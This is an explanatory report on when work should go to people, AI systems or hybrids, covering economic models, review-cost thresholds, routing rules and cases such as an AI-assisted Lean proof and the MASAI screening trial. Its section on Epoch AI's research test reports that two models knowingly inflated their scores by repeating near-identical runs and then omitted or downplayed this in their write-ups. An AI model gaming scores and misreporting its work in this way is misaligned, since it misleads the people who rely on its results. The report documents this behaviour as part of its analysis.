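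| Some firms employ people | A machine costs at least as much as that wage, and some workforce that includes people produces more per worker than machines alone |
| Human firms and machine firms, but no mixed ones | As in the row above, with one type of person, and mixed firms produce less per worker than the matching average of all-human and all-machine firms |
| Mixed firms | Machines cost the same as that wage, there is one type of person, mixed firms produce more than the matching average, and an all-human firm would gain by adding some machines |

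Imas and colleagues give an example in which people and machines produce more in separate firms than in mixed ones. Both have the same task skills, but people coordinate better, at 0.8 against 0.4. Their formula gives a best output per worker of 1.61 for an all-human firm, 1.10 for an all-machine firm and 1.26 for an even mix. The separate firms average 1.36, so mixing wastes some of the people's talent for coordination. The all-machine firms survive because there aren't enough people to meet demand.

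In their example of mixing, people score 2 and 1 on the two task skills, machines score 1 and 2, and both coordinate equally well. A firm of only people or only machines has a competence of 1.33, while an even mix of the same number of workers has 1.5, or 12.5% more. Complementary skills favour mixed firms, as in the two-part job, but a large difference in how well people and machines coordinate can outweigh this advantage.

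These examples set the cost of a machine equal to the lowest wage people would accept. When a machine costs far less than a person, as on GDPval, the model's conditions for guaranteeing people work no longer hold, though people may still have a role.

The type of firm also affects whether people lose their jobs gradually or all at once as machines improve. In one simulation, a mixed firm gradually cut its human specialists from 4.58 to zero as the AI's task skills rose from 3 to about 3.3. In another, all 12 specialists kept their jobs until the AI's coordination reached about 0.85, when machine-only firms became cheaper than human-only ones and all 12 lost their jobs at once. These results come from a theoretical model, and Imas and colleagues say they aren't forecasts.

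### When dividing the work fails

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, distinguish jobs by how costly it is to separate their tasks. In a weak bundle, AI takes over some tasks and the person's job shrinks to the rest. In a strong bundle, AI can improve the person's performance but can't take over any of the tasks.

A talk summary from Princeton lists what can keep a job's tasks bundled together: the need to synchronise actions, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that can only be measured jointly. It gives the example of radiologists, who read scans but also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, but radiology is now among the highest-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels. High demand for scans could also explain some of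 this, so the hiring figures alone don't show that bundling protected radiologists' jobs.

Other jobs can be divided, but doing so takes too much effort to be worthwhile. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, attributes this effort to context, because whoever receives the work has to reconstruct what came before. In Gans's model, automation splits a job when the machine's interface is standardised, so someone else can run it. If running the machine requires knowing the rest of the case, the task tends to stay with the person who knows it, and that person's job may grow. An insurer could therefore separate a fraud check based on a standard form more easily than one that depends on a long phone call with the customer.

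Finally, the machine may become good enough at every part of a job to do better alone. In the two-part job, the person's only advantage is in decisions. If the machine got 96% of decisions right instead of 70%, it would complete 91.2% of jobs by itself, more than the 90.25% that the pair completes with perfect handoffs. With imperfect handoffs, the machine overtakes the pair before it matches the person at decisions. If one handoff in ten fails, the machine does better alone once it gets more than 85.5% of decisions right, compared with the person's 95%.

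## How task difficulty shifts the advantage

Tasks are hard for different reasons, and each affects the choice between a person, a machine and a hybrid differently. A task may be unlike anything the worker has learned to handle, have many parts, require great accuracy, or produce a result that is difficult to check. Work therefore may not divide as many people expect, with machines doing the easy tasks, people the hard ones, and hybrids those in between. The harm a mistake can do is separate from difficulty, since the dose on a medicine bottle is easy to read but misreading it can kill someone.

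### Four kinds of difficulty

Under the earlier rule, the machine should go first when *p* > (*a* + *r*)/*h*, where *p* is its chance of success, *a* is the cost of an attempt, *r* is the cost of a review and *h* is the cost of a person's work. If an attempt costs $2, a review $40 and a person's work $280, *p* has to be above 15%.

Novelty lowers *p* but can also raise *h*, so the advantage depends on how much harder the new task is for the machine and for the person. A machine that handles 90% of ordinary claims might handle only 10% of claims on a new type of policy, and a person should then do those alone. But if the policy is also new to the person and doubles the time they need, *h* rises to $560, the threshold falls to 7.5%, and the machine is once again worth trying.

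Small differences in reliability matter more when a job has many steps. A machine that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job without error only 37% of the time, while a person who gets each step right 99.5% of the time does so 61% of the time. Checking the machine's work along the way can help. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, calculates how often a person must check so that each stretch of machine work has at least an 80% chance of being right. At 95% reliability per step, the person has to check every 4 steps, and at 99%, every 22. At 99.9%, the interval is 223 steps, so the machine could do the whole 100-step job unsupervised.

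When a task requires greater accuracy, fewer of the machine's outputs are acceptable, and a machine that can meet the standard usually costs more. The more parts a task has, the more accurate each part must be. If a driver's vehicle inspection consists of 20 separate checks and may go wrong 5% of the time, each check may go wrong only about 0.25% of the time.

Tasks that are harder to check have a higher *r*, which can matter more than anything else in the formula. Suppose the machine succeeds only once in 50 independent attempts. If a person has to review each attempt for $40, a success costs $2,100 on average, compared with $280 for doing the task by hand. If a computer can check the attempts for free, a success costs $100 on average. The threshold for *p* then falls from 15% to 0.7%, and the machine can do the job alone even though nearly all its attempts fail.

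### How much accuracy is worth buying

The model in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* deals mainly with required accuracy. It covers tasks that consist of choosing from a fixed list, such as deciding whether a scan is normal, and is used to determine what level of machine accuracy a firm should pay for. A person then finishes whatever the machine leaves undone.

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to convert accuracy into labour saved. When the possible answers are equally likely, entropy can be counted as the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one. Picking out one bird species from eight takes three questions, because each answer halves the list. If the machine narrows the list to two equally likely species, the person has one question left, so the machine has done two-thirds of the work.

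Most jobs tolerate some error, so the person doesn't have to remove all the uncertainty. The share of labour saved is therefore

(uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the machine leaves) / (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the job allows),

up to a maximum of 100%. If the job allows half a question's worth of uncertainty, the machine in the example saves 2/2.5, or 80%. The researchers measure what the machine leaves by its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the machine gave to the right answer. Confident mistakes therefore count heavily.

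The link between entropy and time comes from experiments in the 1950s, in which the time people took to choose between options rose in proportion to the entropy of the choice. Later studies found similar patterns in reading and in yes-or-no decisions. Applying these results to a working day is a large extrapolation. The model also assumes that people start exactly where the machine stopped, but the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment took 4% longer when they saw the machine's estimates.

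To estimate how cost rises with accuracy, the researchers trained an image classifier in 80 settings, varying the number of categories, the amount of data and the model size, and fitted a curve to its errors. For a task with 10 categories, the curve implies that halving the loss caused by too little training takes about five times as many training steps, and halving the loss caused by too little data takes more than 100 times as much data. The cost of accuracy is convex, meaning that each further improvement costs more than the last.

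The number of categories also affects how much labour a system can replace. With two categories, a small system could replace 80% of the labour. A larger system, trained with 100 times the computation and four times the data, could replace 91%. With 500 categories, the small system could replace 35% and the larger one 75%.

Each unit of uncertainty the machine removes saves the same amount in wages but costs more than the previous unit. A firm should keep improving the machine's accuracy until the next unit would cost more than it saves. If every unit up to the required standard pays for itself, full automation is best. If units start to cost more than they save before then, partial automation is best. In either case, the firm should automate only if the total saving also covers the fixed cost of building the system.

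In an invented example, a system costs $3.5 million to build and maintain for five years, plus $6 million times the square of the share of labour it replaces.

| Five years' wages for the work | Best share to automate | Saving after all costs |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | None | $0 |
| $10 million | 83% | $0.7 million |
| $20 million | 100% | $10.5 million |

The task is equally difficult in all three rows and only the amount of work differs, yet the best choice goes from a person alone to full automation. Partial automation is best only if the wages are between about $9.2 million and $12 million.

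### One firm or the whole economy

The researchers applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations. To estimate how accurate workers are at each task, they surveyed 3,778 "domain experts" in 2023. These were respondents on the online platform Prolific who had at least two years' work experience and said they were familiar with the occupation. About ten people answered for each task, and the researchers used their average estimate of a worker's usual error rate as the standard the machine had to meet. GPT-4o estimated how many decisions and categories each task involves and how much of it is visual, and five researchers reviewed its answers.

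The results depend almost entirely on how many firms share a system. The percentages are shares of the pay for the visual part of these tasks.

| Who uses one system | Partial automation | Full automation | Total worth automating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single firm | 8.4% | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| The whole US economy | 3.8% | 95.8% | 99.6% |

When each firm builds its own system, more than 99.99% of firms should automate nothing, because most are too small to recover the fixed cost. Sharing a system among firms in the same narrow industry group raises the total to 96.7%.

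The paper concludes that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome. Its figures support this for systems that one firm builds for itself, but not for shared systems, where nearly everything is fully automated. Even the partly automated systems at the industry-group level replace 93% of the visual labour on average.

"Full automation" here covers only the visual part of a task. A driver inspecting a truck also listens to the engine, so the whole task may still be a hybrid. Even if the whole economy shared one system, the work worth automating would account for less than 4% of all US pay.

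Two occupations show the effect of complexity when firms in an industry group share a system. Airport security screeners spend about 24% of their time on the visual tasks studied, mostly with 15 or fewer categories, and the model fully automates nearly all of it. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on such tasks, but these involve more than 250 categories, and the model only partially automates less than half of that time and fully automates none of it.

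The 11% figure probably doesn't carry over to general models such as Claude or GPT. It is based on a fixed cost of about $3.5 million per system, which the researchers took from a single IBM project that didn't involve images. An employer who uses a general model pays by the task, and the fee was under a dollar per task on GDPval. The employer must still pay to connect the model to the firm's own files and test it, but the barrier for small firms is much lower.

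Other parts of the model fit general-purpose AI less well. Writing a legal memo isn't choosing from a fixed list, so there is no obvious starting entropy to measure. Fixing a bad draft can also take longer than writing from scratch, while in the model a machine never adds to the person's work. The researchers argue that the same reasoning should apply to language models because they show similar diminishing returns. That may be right, but someone would have to estimate the costs again.

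### The novelty bottleneck

Liang's model is closer to how people use general AI models. A person gives an AI agent a large task that involves many decisions. Some are novel, meaning that the agent can't infer what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the agent's work and correct the remaining errors. Splitting the task into pieces also takes effort, but the simulations don't include it.

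Suppose a task has 1,000 decisions, 300 of them novel. Specifying a novel decision takes one unit of effort, and correcting an error takes two. A person working without an agent would need one unit per decision, or 1,000 units. In Liang's settings, an ordinary agent correctly makes 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones. A better agent correctly makes 99% and 70%, catches 80% of its own mistakes and needs less checking.

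| Human effort | Ordinary agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying 300 novel decisions | 300 | 300 |
| Checking the work | 50 | 20 |
| Correcting errors (245 or about 19) | 490 | 39 |
| **Total** | **840** | **359** |

The ordinary agent saves the person effort only if fewer than 37% of the decisions are novel. If 80% are novel, the hybrid takes twice as much human effort as working alone. With the better agent, the threshold rises to 87%. Better agents therefore move a lot of work from human-only to hybrid. Most of the remaining effort goes into specification, and that effort falls only if fewer decisions are novel to the agent.

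Liang concludes that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, however good the agent is, until the agent can do everything. This follows from assuming that a fixed share of decisions is novel and that each novel decision takes the same effort. The simulations confirm the conclusion because they use the same assumptions, as Liang acknowledges.

Both assumptions can fail. One instruction, such as "follow our house style", may settle hundreds of decisions. An agent may also learn what the person wants as it works. If its chance of needing help fell to a half at the second decision, a third at the third and so on, the person would have to specify only about 7 of the 1,000 decisions.

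In March 2026, Liang wrote that no current system learned this way during a task. Newer models have made some progress on a related ability. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten rounds of a board game. Ou's result weakens Liang's assumption but doesn't refute it, because learning the rules of a game from repeated play is easier to measure than learning an employer's preferences during a project.

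The evidence for the model is indirect. Liang cites a 2025 trial by METR, a group that tests AI systems. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on their own projects and took 19% longer when they could use AI. Liang attributes this to the tasks being novel to the AI. He also notes that agents solved 65–75% of the problems in a benchmark of mostly short software repairs, but only 19–21% in one that required larger changes across several files.

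Both results fit the model, but neither includes a separate measure of novelty, and the larger changes also had more parts. The results also don't show how human effort grows as tasks get longer, which is the model's main claim. The tools were mostly from 2025.

### Chess after Deep Blue

People who expect to stay ahead of machines on the hardest tasks usually cite novelty and complexity. Chess once seemed to be such a task, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People were still useful as partners to computers for some time afterward. Kasparov's 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* describes a 2005 online tournament in which players could team up with other people and with computers. Human-machine teams beat even the strongest computers. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, and Kasparov credits their skill at directing the machines.

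On that evidence, teams of people and machines still outperformed either alone eight years after Deep Blue's victory, although a tournament is not a controlled experiment. A person's chess strength was also a poor guide to their value in a team, since the amateurs finished ahead of grandmasters.

The advantage should shrink as chess programs improve, because a human partner can help only where the program would have gone wrong. Suppose a program makes a losing mistake in one game in ten and its partner catches half of these mistakes. The partner then saves five games in a hundred, so the pair still does better than the program alone even if the partner spoils a few others. If the program makes such a mistake only once in a thousand games, the partner can save at most one game per thousand, and a single bad override in those games would cancel that gain.

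Chess programs are now far stronger than any human player, so people have very little to correct. The 2005 tournament can't show when people stopped improving the programs' play, or whether a careful team of people and programs still has a small edge over a program alone.

### Who proved the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was a much harder test and had gone unsolved for more than 150 years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, explains that the proof was written as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as a traditional paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

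*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement about who did what. He had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says Claude made tens of astonishing contributions, such as suggesting how long a chain of transformations the argument needed. By this account, he chose the direction and Claude did much of the hardest work that followed. This is one participant's description, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

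In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that Alpöge's guidance over several months was essential and that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Testing this would mean giving Claude the same time and computing power without Alpöge. The proof is strong evidence of augmentation, since no mathematician had managed it unaided, but without that test we can't tell whether there was synergy.

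Other people contributed before the work began. Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of more than two million lines of mathematics. Marcus points out that hundreds or even thousands of people wrote it over several years. Mathlib already contained a precise statement of the Riemann Hypothesis that experts had examined. In Liang's terms, people had finished most of the specification in advance, and that single statement was enough to specify a proof of any length.

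Computers did most of the checking of the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts compiled without errors on the day of the proof's release, and that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A person reading one line a second for 40 hours a week would need more than two years just to read it all.

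The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. They had confirmed that the statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. People still had to decide what to check and build the tools, but nobody had to follow the argument.

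In an earlier project on Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude translated the existing proof into Lean in 11 days with limited human guidance, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026). People had supplied the mathematical ideas decades earlier, and the machine did the long, exacting work of making every step checkable. With the Riemann Hypothesis, the machine also supplied many of the ideas.

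### A training method the machines didn't find

Models did much worse on a far less famous problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training AI. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method, invented by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access.

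GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over existing methods, after adjusting for its slower training. The method seems to have come from the model's existing knowledge of earlier work. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and benefiting from the luckiest ones. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will be almost two points above the average. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable's mentioned them only in passing.

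SDPO was hard to implement as well as to find, so knowing about it helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised details of SDPO, got the highest score by partly rebuilding it but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

The test compares the models with a successful, published invention, which many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to match. It also didn't include a human-machine team, so it can't show how much human guidance would have helped. The result may soon be outdated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

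### Does checkability matter more than difficulty?

Proving the Riemann Hypothesis is considered much harder than inventing a training method, yet AI contributed far more to the proof. One explanation is that a computer can check a proof easily and exactly. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Marcus expects much less from them, because formal checking is straightforward in mathematics but difficult in fields such as medicine and business. Both think checkability is decisive, but they disagree about how much other work can be checked well enough.

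Liang's model gives a rough idea of how strong the effect could be. In one version, human effort per decision is

*ν*(1 − 0.8*v*) + 0.05(1 − *v*) + 0.02,

where *ν* is the share of decisions that are novel and *v* is how far a machine can check the results, from 0 to 1. An entirely novel task that a machine can check completely takes 0.22 units per decision. So does a task that is only 15% novel but that no machine can check. The 0.8 is an assumption about how many errors the agent can fix with the help of automatic checks, so the comparison illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it.

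Epoch's test shows that a score doesn't always remove the need for human review. The training task had a score, but each measurement took expensive computing time and varied by chance, so the models could raise the score without improving the method. Someone had to go through their work to see whether the method had improved. By contrast, a Lean checker gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting a failed proof doesn't make it pass.

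Results on ordinary work are also evidence against a simple ranking by difficulty. Epoch gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These cases differ in more than how easily the results can be checked. Claude had an expert's guidance on the Riemann Hypothesis, the models in Epoch's training test worked alone, and the projects used different models. Difficulty matters even when checking is free, because cheap checking makes a low success rate affordable only up to a point. At $2 per attempt, each success costs an average of $100 if one attempt in 50 succeeds, but $2 million if one in a million does.

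The check also has to cover what the person wants. In *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, Cornelißen (2026) points out that nobody has yet understood the proof. That doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true, but a mathematician who wants to know why it is true needs a good explanation, and Lean can't check whether an explanation is good.

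## How the cost of errors changes the choice

The proof assistant Lean checks a proof exactly and almost for free. Human reviewers cost money and miss errors, so whether to pay for one depends on how much damage an uncaught error would do.

### When review pays

Suppose a machine gets a share *q* of its outputs wrong. A reviewer checks every output at a cost of *r* and catches a share *d* of the errors. Repairing a caught error costs *h*, and a missed error causes a loss of *L*. Without review, the expected loss is *qL* per task. With review, the expected cost is

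*r* + *qdh* + *q*(1 − *d*)*L*.

The machine's fee is the same either way, so it drops out. Review pays when this cost is below *qL*, which rearranges to

***L* > *h* + *r*/(*qd*).**

The more accurate a machine is, the more expensive its errors must be to justify the same human review. If a share *q* of the machine's outputs contain errors, and a reviewer catches a share *d* of those errors at a cost of *r* per output, finding one error costs *r*/(*qd*) on average. Suppose the machine's error rate is 10%, the reviewer catches 70% of errors, each review costs $40, and each repair costs $280. Finding an error then costs $571, and with the repair included, review is worthwhile only if a missed error would cost more than about $850. If the error rate falls to 1%, the reviewer has to read ten times as many outputs to find an error, and the threshold rises to about $6,000.

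| Machine's error rate | Reviewer catches 35% | Reviewer catches 70% | Reviewer catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,420 | $850 | $680 |
| 1% | $11,700 | $6,000 | $4,280 |
| 0.1% | $114,600 | $57,400 | $40,300 |

If a machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and its reviewer becomes less careful as a result, halving the detection rate, the threshold rises from $850 to $11,700.

Employers seldom know the detection rate, but they can estimate it by planting errors in the work. A reviewer who finds 14 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 70%, although with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones a machine makes.

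### Reviewers who overturn correct work

Reviewers also reject some correct outputs. If someone then redoes the work correctly, the mistake costs only the repair. If the reviewer rejects 5% of correct outputs, the error cost above which review saves money rises from about $850 to $1,030 for the machine with a 10% error rate, and from about $6,000 to $8,000 for the machine with a 1% error rate.

It is much worse if the reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Let *g* be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils in this way. Review then removes *qd* errors per output and adds (1 − *q*)*g*, so it lowers the error rate only if

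*qd* > (1 − *q*)*g*.

Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors and spoils 1% of correct outputs. Over 1,000 outputs from a machine with a 10% error rate, the reviewer removes 70 errors and adds 9. If the machine's error rate is 1%, the same reviewer removes 7 errors and adds about 10. In that second case, review makes the results worse however serious each error is, and the harm grows as errors become more serious.

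### When the person should work alone

An employer could also leave the machine out. If a person charges *h* for the whole task and gets a share *e* wrong, the expected cost is *h* + *eL*. As *L* grows, the error rates outweigh everything else, so at very high stakes the person alone beats the reviewed machine only if

***e* < *q*(1 − *d*).**

The right-hand side is the share of outputs that still contain an error after review. For the machine with 10% errors and a reviewer who catches 70%, it is 3%. (This assumes that every repair is correct. If repaired work contains errors at the person's usual rate, the limit rises to about 3.2%.)

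The table gives the expected cost per task, assuming that machine and reviewer, a $2 machine fee, and two people who each charge $280. One person makes errors on 2% of tasks and the other on 5%.

| Loss per error | Machine-only | Hybrid | Person with 2% errors | Person with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | **$52** | $77 | $290 | $305 |
| $5,000 | $502 | **$212** | $380 | $530 |
| $50,000 | $5,002 | $1,562 | **$1,280** | $2,780 |

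The more careful person becomes a better choice than the hybrid once an error costs more than about $21,800. The other person is never the better choice, because they cost more than the hybrid and make more mistakes. If the machine's error rate fell to 1% and the reviewer still caught the same share of errors, only 0.3% of outputs would contain an error after review, and the hybrid would be a better choice than even the careful person, however much an error cost.

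In this comparison, someone reviews the machine's work but no one reviews the person's. A colleague who caught 70% of the careful person's errors would cut their error rate from 2% to 0.6%. If both were checked equally well, the better choice at very high stakes would be whichever makes fewer mistakes before review, which here is the person. An employer deciding about dangerous work should therefore compare policies that include the same amount of checking.

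### Who should do the most valuable work?

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends the machine alone for low-value tasks, a human-machine hybrid for mid-value tasks and a person alone for the most valuable. In Zanardelli's simulation, by contrast, the hybrid is the better choice when errors are very expensive, provided that it has synergy.

UpBench is a benchmark of 322 real jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. The jobs were simple and fixed-price, and freelancers had already completed them and been paid. Experts wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, and an AI agent passed only if it met every criterion marked critical or important. When an agent failed, an expert could explain what was wrong and let it revise the work.

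| Model | Jobs completed at first attempt | After one round of feedback | Share of retried failures that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Yi and colleagues define a policy's net value as its success rate times the task's value, minus the policy's cost. The earlier break-even rule then applies, with the task's value replacing the cost of an error.

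For Claude, feedback raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points, so it was worth at most about 11% of a job's value, or roughly $23 on a $200 job. Upwork's *Human+Agent Productivity Index*, the company's own presentation of the results, puts 90% of the budgets between $10 and $200. A job can be worth more to a client than its price, but the expert would still have to work quickly. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* reports that the runs with human guidance took 14.5 minutes, compared with 3.6 for the agents alone.

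In this formula, a failed job loses its value and does no further harm. Adding a separate loss *L* for each failure doesn't change the advice about the most valuable work. With a success rate of *s*, a value of *V* and a cost of *c*, net value becomes

*sV* − *c* − (1 − *s*)*L* = *s*(*V* + *L*) − *L* − *c*.

The −*L* term is the same for every policy, so the thresholds stay the same but apply to *V* + *L* instead of *V*. When that sum is large enough, the policy with the highest success rate is best. Yi and colleagues' advice requires the person to be more reliable than the hybrid, while Zanardelli's result requires the reverse. The two models therefore differ in their assumed success rates, but the same rule determines the best policy in both.

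Synergy doesn't quite guarantee Zanardelli's conclusion, though. His simulation penalises only large shortfalls, and a hybrid with a better average could still have more of them.

UpBench's design favours the person working alone in two ways. It includes only jobs that freelancers had already completed, and it lets the expert in the hybrid comment on a failed job but not finish it. If the expert instead took over the 48.8% of jobs that Claude still failed after feedback and completed 95% of them, the hybrid would complete 97.6% of all jobs, compared with 95% for the same expert alone. This assumes that the expert recognises every failure, a detection rate of 100%.

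The agents were also weaker than those a client could use now. All three models date from 2025, and Yi and colleagues gave them no web access and few tools. The researchers call their thresholds approximate and expect them to shift with model quality, task type and the price of labour.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the human feedback. An agent that tries again may succeed by luck, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't have agents retry the failed jobs without feedback. Upwork's page for the index still describes the original 322 jobs and mentions no such control. By the earlier estimate, GLM 5.2 succeeded on about 27% of its second attempts at GDPval tasks without feedback. The tasks and the standard for success were different, but UpBench's rescue rates were only 18% to 23%, so plain retries could account for much of them.

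### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

All of these comparisons apply one policy to every case. Routing by case instead lets the machine decide when its confidence is high and sends the rest to a person, as in the best arrangements in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky. The cost of errors determines how high that confidence must be.

Let *p* be the machine's chance of being right on a particular case. If the machine decides, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. A person whose time costs *c* and who gets a share *e* of such cases wrong costs *c* + *eL*. The case should go to the person when

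**1 − *p* > *e* + *c*/*L*.**

Suppose a person costs $12 per case and is wrong 5% of the time. If an error costs $50, the person should take the cases on which the machine is less than 71% likely to be right. If an error costs $1,000, the cut-off rises to about 94%. More expensive errors justify giving people more cases, but the cut-off never goes above 95%, because beyond that point the machine is more reliable than the person.

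This rule must use the person's error rate on the doubtful cases, which people may also find hard, as they did in the fact-checking experiment.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) uses this kind of routing on a test set of 952 questions. The model's answer stands when its confidence is high, and people see only a subset of 191 low-confidence questions. The paper also tries routing within a question by splitting it into smaller problems, asking people for help when the model's confidence on a problem is below 0.8, and having the model combine the answers.

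Routing depends on the machine reporting low confidence when it might be wrong. Nobody reviews a case that the machine gets wrong with 99% confidence, so the error goes through. An employer can guard against this by checking a random sample of the cases that the machine decided. If 300 such cases contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. When errors do more harm, an employer needs to show a lower error rate, which takes a larger sample.

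### How many cases can one person take?

The routing rule treats each case separately, but a person's error rate rises when they receive too many cases. Suppose someone gets 2% of cases wrong when they have ten to do and 4% when they have eleven. The eleventh case raises their expected number of errors from 0.20 to 0.44, an increase of 0.24, so the machine should keep that case unless its own chance of getting it wrong is above 24%.

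Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, work out which cases a machine should refer to a person when the person's accuracy depends on workload. For each possible number of referrals, the machine calculates how much referring each case would reduce the expected cost, given the person's accuracy at that workload. It picks that many cases, taking those with the largest reductions, and adds up the reductions. It then chooses the number of referrals with the largest total.

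The method also allows for different costs for the two kinds of error. In the experiment, volunteers watched a simulated radar screen and used a set of rules to classify objects as hostile or not. They lost 12 points for missing a hostile object and 8 for a false alarm. A person who followed the rules perfectly would catch 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6% of the others. For such a person, the formula assigns an object to the person if the machine's estimate of the chance that it is hostile falls between about 3% and 83%. The range isn't centred on 50% because the two errors have different costs and the person is better at avoiding false alarms than misses.

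The volunteers had two minutes for each batch and took about 9 to 15 seconds per object. Kaza and colleagues first measured how accuracy changed as the load rose from 6 to 15 objects. In a second experiment, with usable data from 14 participants, they compared their method with one that referred seven objects from each batch of 30 at random. Their method had a clearly lower average cost, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

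Random referral is a weak baseline, however, because it uses none of the machine's information about each object. In the simulations, a simpler method that always referred the same number of well-chosen objects did almost as well as the full one, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right objects rather than from adjusting the number in each batch.

The researchers also excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks, which removed 10 of the 28 volunteers in the first experiment. Some of those 10 may have coped worst with a heavy load. An employer who can't exclude slow workers should probably refer fewer cases than these estimates suggest.

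### Breast-cancer screening

The Swedish MASAI trial also tested routing on a large scale in cancer screening, where a missed cancer can be fatal and a false alarm means further tests for a healthy woman. It randomly assigned 105,934 women who came for screening between April 2021 and December 2022 to one of two procedures.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes two procedures for reading breast screening images. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other, an AI system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to read the images before turning on the AI's marks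 around suspicious areas.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported this rate in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, after following the women long enough to count these cancers.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
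| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI procedure used 44% fewer readings and detected 29% more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be chance. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval is below that limit.

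The AI procedure found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which appear after screening (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Random assignment should have given both groups roughly the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones found with AI were probably of a kind that grew too slowly to appear within two years in the other group. Some might never have caused harm. These extra detections also raise the share of cancers that screening caught in the AI group, because similar cancers in the other group were never diagnosed and so weren't counted as missed.

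Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, and most of the additional invasive cancers were small and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Finding these cancers early may make treatment easier, but the trial hasn't yet shown that doing so saves lives.

In the study by Hernström and colleagues, AI replaced most of the second readings, saving about 0.92 readings per woman. It therefore saves money on reading if its fee per woman is less than 92% of the price of one reading. This comparison leaves out the cost of treating the extra cancers and any savings from finding them early. The researchers said a full economic analysis was under way.

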